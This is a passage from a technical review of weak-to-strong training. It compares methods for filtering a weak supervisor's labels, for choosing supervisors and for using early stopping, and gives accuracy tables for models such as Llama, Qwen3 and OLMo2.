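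The table shows results for the threshold with the highest test accuracy, so it overstates what a developer without ground truth could expect. A threshold of 70% was best for Llama on MATH, but it left DeepSeek slightly below its score with no filter. With a threshold of 100%, Llama scored 22.6%, worse than its supervisor. The gains were much smaller on SciQ, the set of science questions. There, the two stages raised a Qwen-14B student from 88.6% to 89.7%, against a ceiling of 93.5%.

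The filter needs only repeated answers, not trusted labels, so it misses any mistake that the supervisor makes consistently. The second stage has the same weakness, because a student that is confidently wrong about a discarded problem gives the same wrong answer each time, and that answer becomes a training label. Filtering the student's answers is still better than accepting them all. With a first-stage threshold of 60% on GSM8K, adding filtered answers raised Llama's accuracy from 80.1% to 81.5%, while adding every answer lowered it to 78.8%.

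### Scoring labels with a trust function

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use trusted labels from a related dataset to learn which weak labels to keep. Their trust function, the small network mentioned earlier, uses the supervisor's activations to score each label. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

They compared this with training on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels and on the same number of correct labels:

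| Task | Supervisor and student | Random weak labels | Highest-scoring weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| MATH | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

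Filtering most clearly prevented harm with Llama. It scored 45.8% on MATH before training, so training on randomly chosen weak labels made it worse, while training on the selected ones brought it close to the score from correct labels. Simpler filters also did worse on the general-knowledge tasks. For OLMo2-13B, selecting labels by the supervisor's confidence gave 75.1%, requiring two supervisors to agree gave 76.7%, and using public reward models gave 78.4%.

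Having fewer wrong labels explains only part of the improvement. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's correct ones. The Qwen3-14B student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the weak labels and well above the 39.9% from randomly chosen puzzles with correct labels. So most of the student's advantage over ordinary training on correct labels came from which puzzles the filter selected. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the advantage, since a random selection with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%.

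The method needs a fair number of trusted labels. In chess, a function trained on 100 labelled examples scored a correct label higher than a wrong one 76% of the time, compared with 96% for a function trained on 50,000. A function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions did so 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

A developer also has to decide how many labels to keep. For the general-knowledge tasks, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many labels as the supervisor got right, up to 2,000, a number they could calculate only with the correct answers. For chess, they instead used 3,000 labelled puzzles to choose a cutoff, aiming for at most 10% wrong labels. The cutoff kept 16% of the available labels and met the target. But after a strict correction for having tried many cutoffs, the lowest error rate they could guarantee was about 15%.

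A trust function doesn't use the student's predictions, so a confidently wrong student can't cause it to reject a correct label. But if the filter tends to keep labels on easy questions, it may still discard the labels that would correct the student. If the people who labelled the related dataset share the supervisor's bias, the function will give biased labels high scores. It needs the supervisor's activations, so it can't score a human supervisor's labels this way.

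Agreement between supervisors can replace trusted labels, but it brings back the problem of shared errors. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses several automatic labellers to judge steps of biological reasoning. It rates each label by how much the labellers agree on that step and, separately, on the 20 most similar steps. Both ratings can be high when the labellers all make the same mistake. The labellers also had access to the correct final answers, which a weak supervisor would not have.

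### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

Li and Cai show that the most accurate of several supervisors can be the wrong choice, because a student doesn't inherit all of a supervisor's errors. A supervisor with large errors that the student can't represent may be more useful than one with small errors that the student copies in full. In one of their simulations, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.34 when the errors were structured and 0.70 when they were spread evenly.

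Their framework also covers early-stopped students, for which the best supervisor can depend on the stopping time. Suppose the truth is e₁, which the student learns at speed 1, and it learns a stray pattern e₂ at speed 0.01. One supervisor outputs 0.7e₁, with a squared error of 0.09. Another outputs e₁ + 0.5e₂, with a squared error of 0.25. The student's squared error is then:

| Training time | Trained on 0.7e₁ | Trained on e₁ + 0.5e₂ |
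|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.0006 |
| 92 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| No stopping | 0.090 | 0.250 |

The less accurate supervisor is far better for a short run and much worse for a long one, so a developer should choose the supervisor and the stopping time together.

Weak labels alone can't settle the choice. In Li and Cai's example of two possible truths that fit the same weak labels, the best mixture gives the two supervisors weights of 5/8 and 3/8 under one truth and reverses them under the other. Correct labels can resolve this, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student. With m supervisors and n correct labels, the expected extra squared error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

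(m − 1)v²/n

where v² is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. With five supervisors, 400 correct labels and v² = 1, this is 0.01.

Correct labels determine the weights, so the student's confidence doesn't affect them. But if every supervisor passes on the same mistake, changing the weights can't remove it. The theory also assumes squared error and a student that is linear in its labels and starts from zero. All the experiments are synthetic. A pretrained student that starts out confidently wrong would need separate treatment.

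Another option is to train a series of increasingly capable models, each on the previous one's labels. Burns and colleagues tried this with two intermediate models. In chess, the students kept improving as they got larger, whereas the accuracy of students trained directly on the weakest labels levelled off. The gains were small on language tasks and absent in reward modelling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues combined a series with trust functions and raised their Qwen3-14B chess student's score from 44.1% to 48.2%. A series by itself needs no extra labels, but a mistake that one student makes confidently becomes part of the next student's training data.

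### Where stopping still helps after filtering

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Uzunoğlu and colleagues report accuracy during training, so their results don't show whether accuracy still peaks before training ends when the labels are filtered. Shi and colleagues always trained for two epochs. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained each student for fewer than 50 steps in their general-knowledge experiments. Short training alone wasn't enough, since OLMo2-13B gained only 0.9 points from random weak labels, compared with 7.1 from the same number of selected ones.

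Stopping early is more likely to matter when many wrong labels pass the filter. In the competition mathematics experiment, the student trained for 20 epochs on the selected labels, about 31% of which were still wrong.

The errors that remain after filtering may also be harder for a stopping rule to handle. Suppose 30 of 100 labels are wrong, 20 because of random slips and 10 because the supervisor prefers long answers. A consistency filter might keep 60 of the 70 correct labels, 4 of the slips and 9 of the errors about long answers. The error rate falls from 30% to 18%, but the share of errors that follow a pattern rises from a third to more than two thirds. A developer who kept using the old 30% error rate in the discrepancy principle would stop too soon. Held-out weak labels that passed the same filter would also be a worse guide, because a larger share of their errors would be ones the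 student can learn.

Burns and colleagues found that early stopping adds to the gains from another method. Before training the student on weak labels for reward modelling, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations, without the human ratings. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Combined with stopping when ground-truth accuracy peaked, it brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, compared with about 0.1 for plain training.

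A developer can also use early stopping to filter the labels. Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data in their artificial task, the student at some point fits every correct training label and none of the wrong ones. A developer who stopped then could discard every label the student disagreed with and continue training on the rest, much as Song and colleagues did with mislabelled photographs. If the developer stopped too late, the student would agree with the wrong labels it had already copied, and the filter would keep them. If the student was confidently wrong from the start, the filter would remove the labels that could have corrected it.
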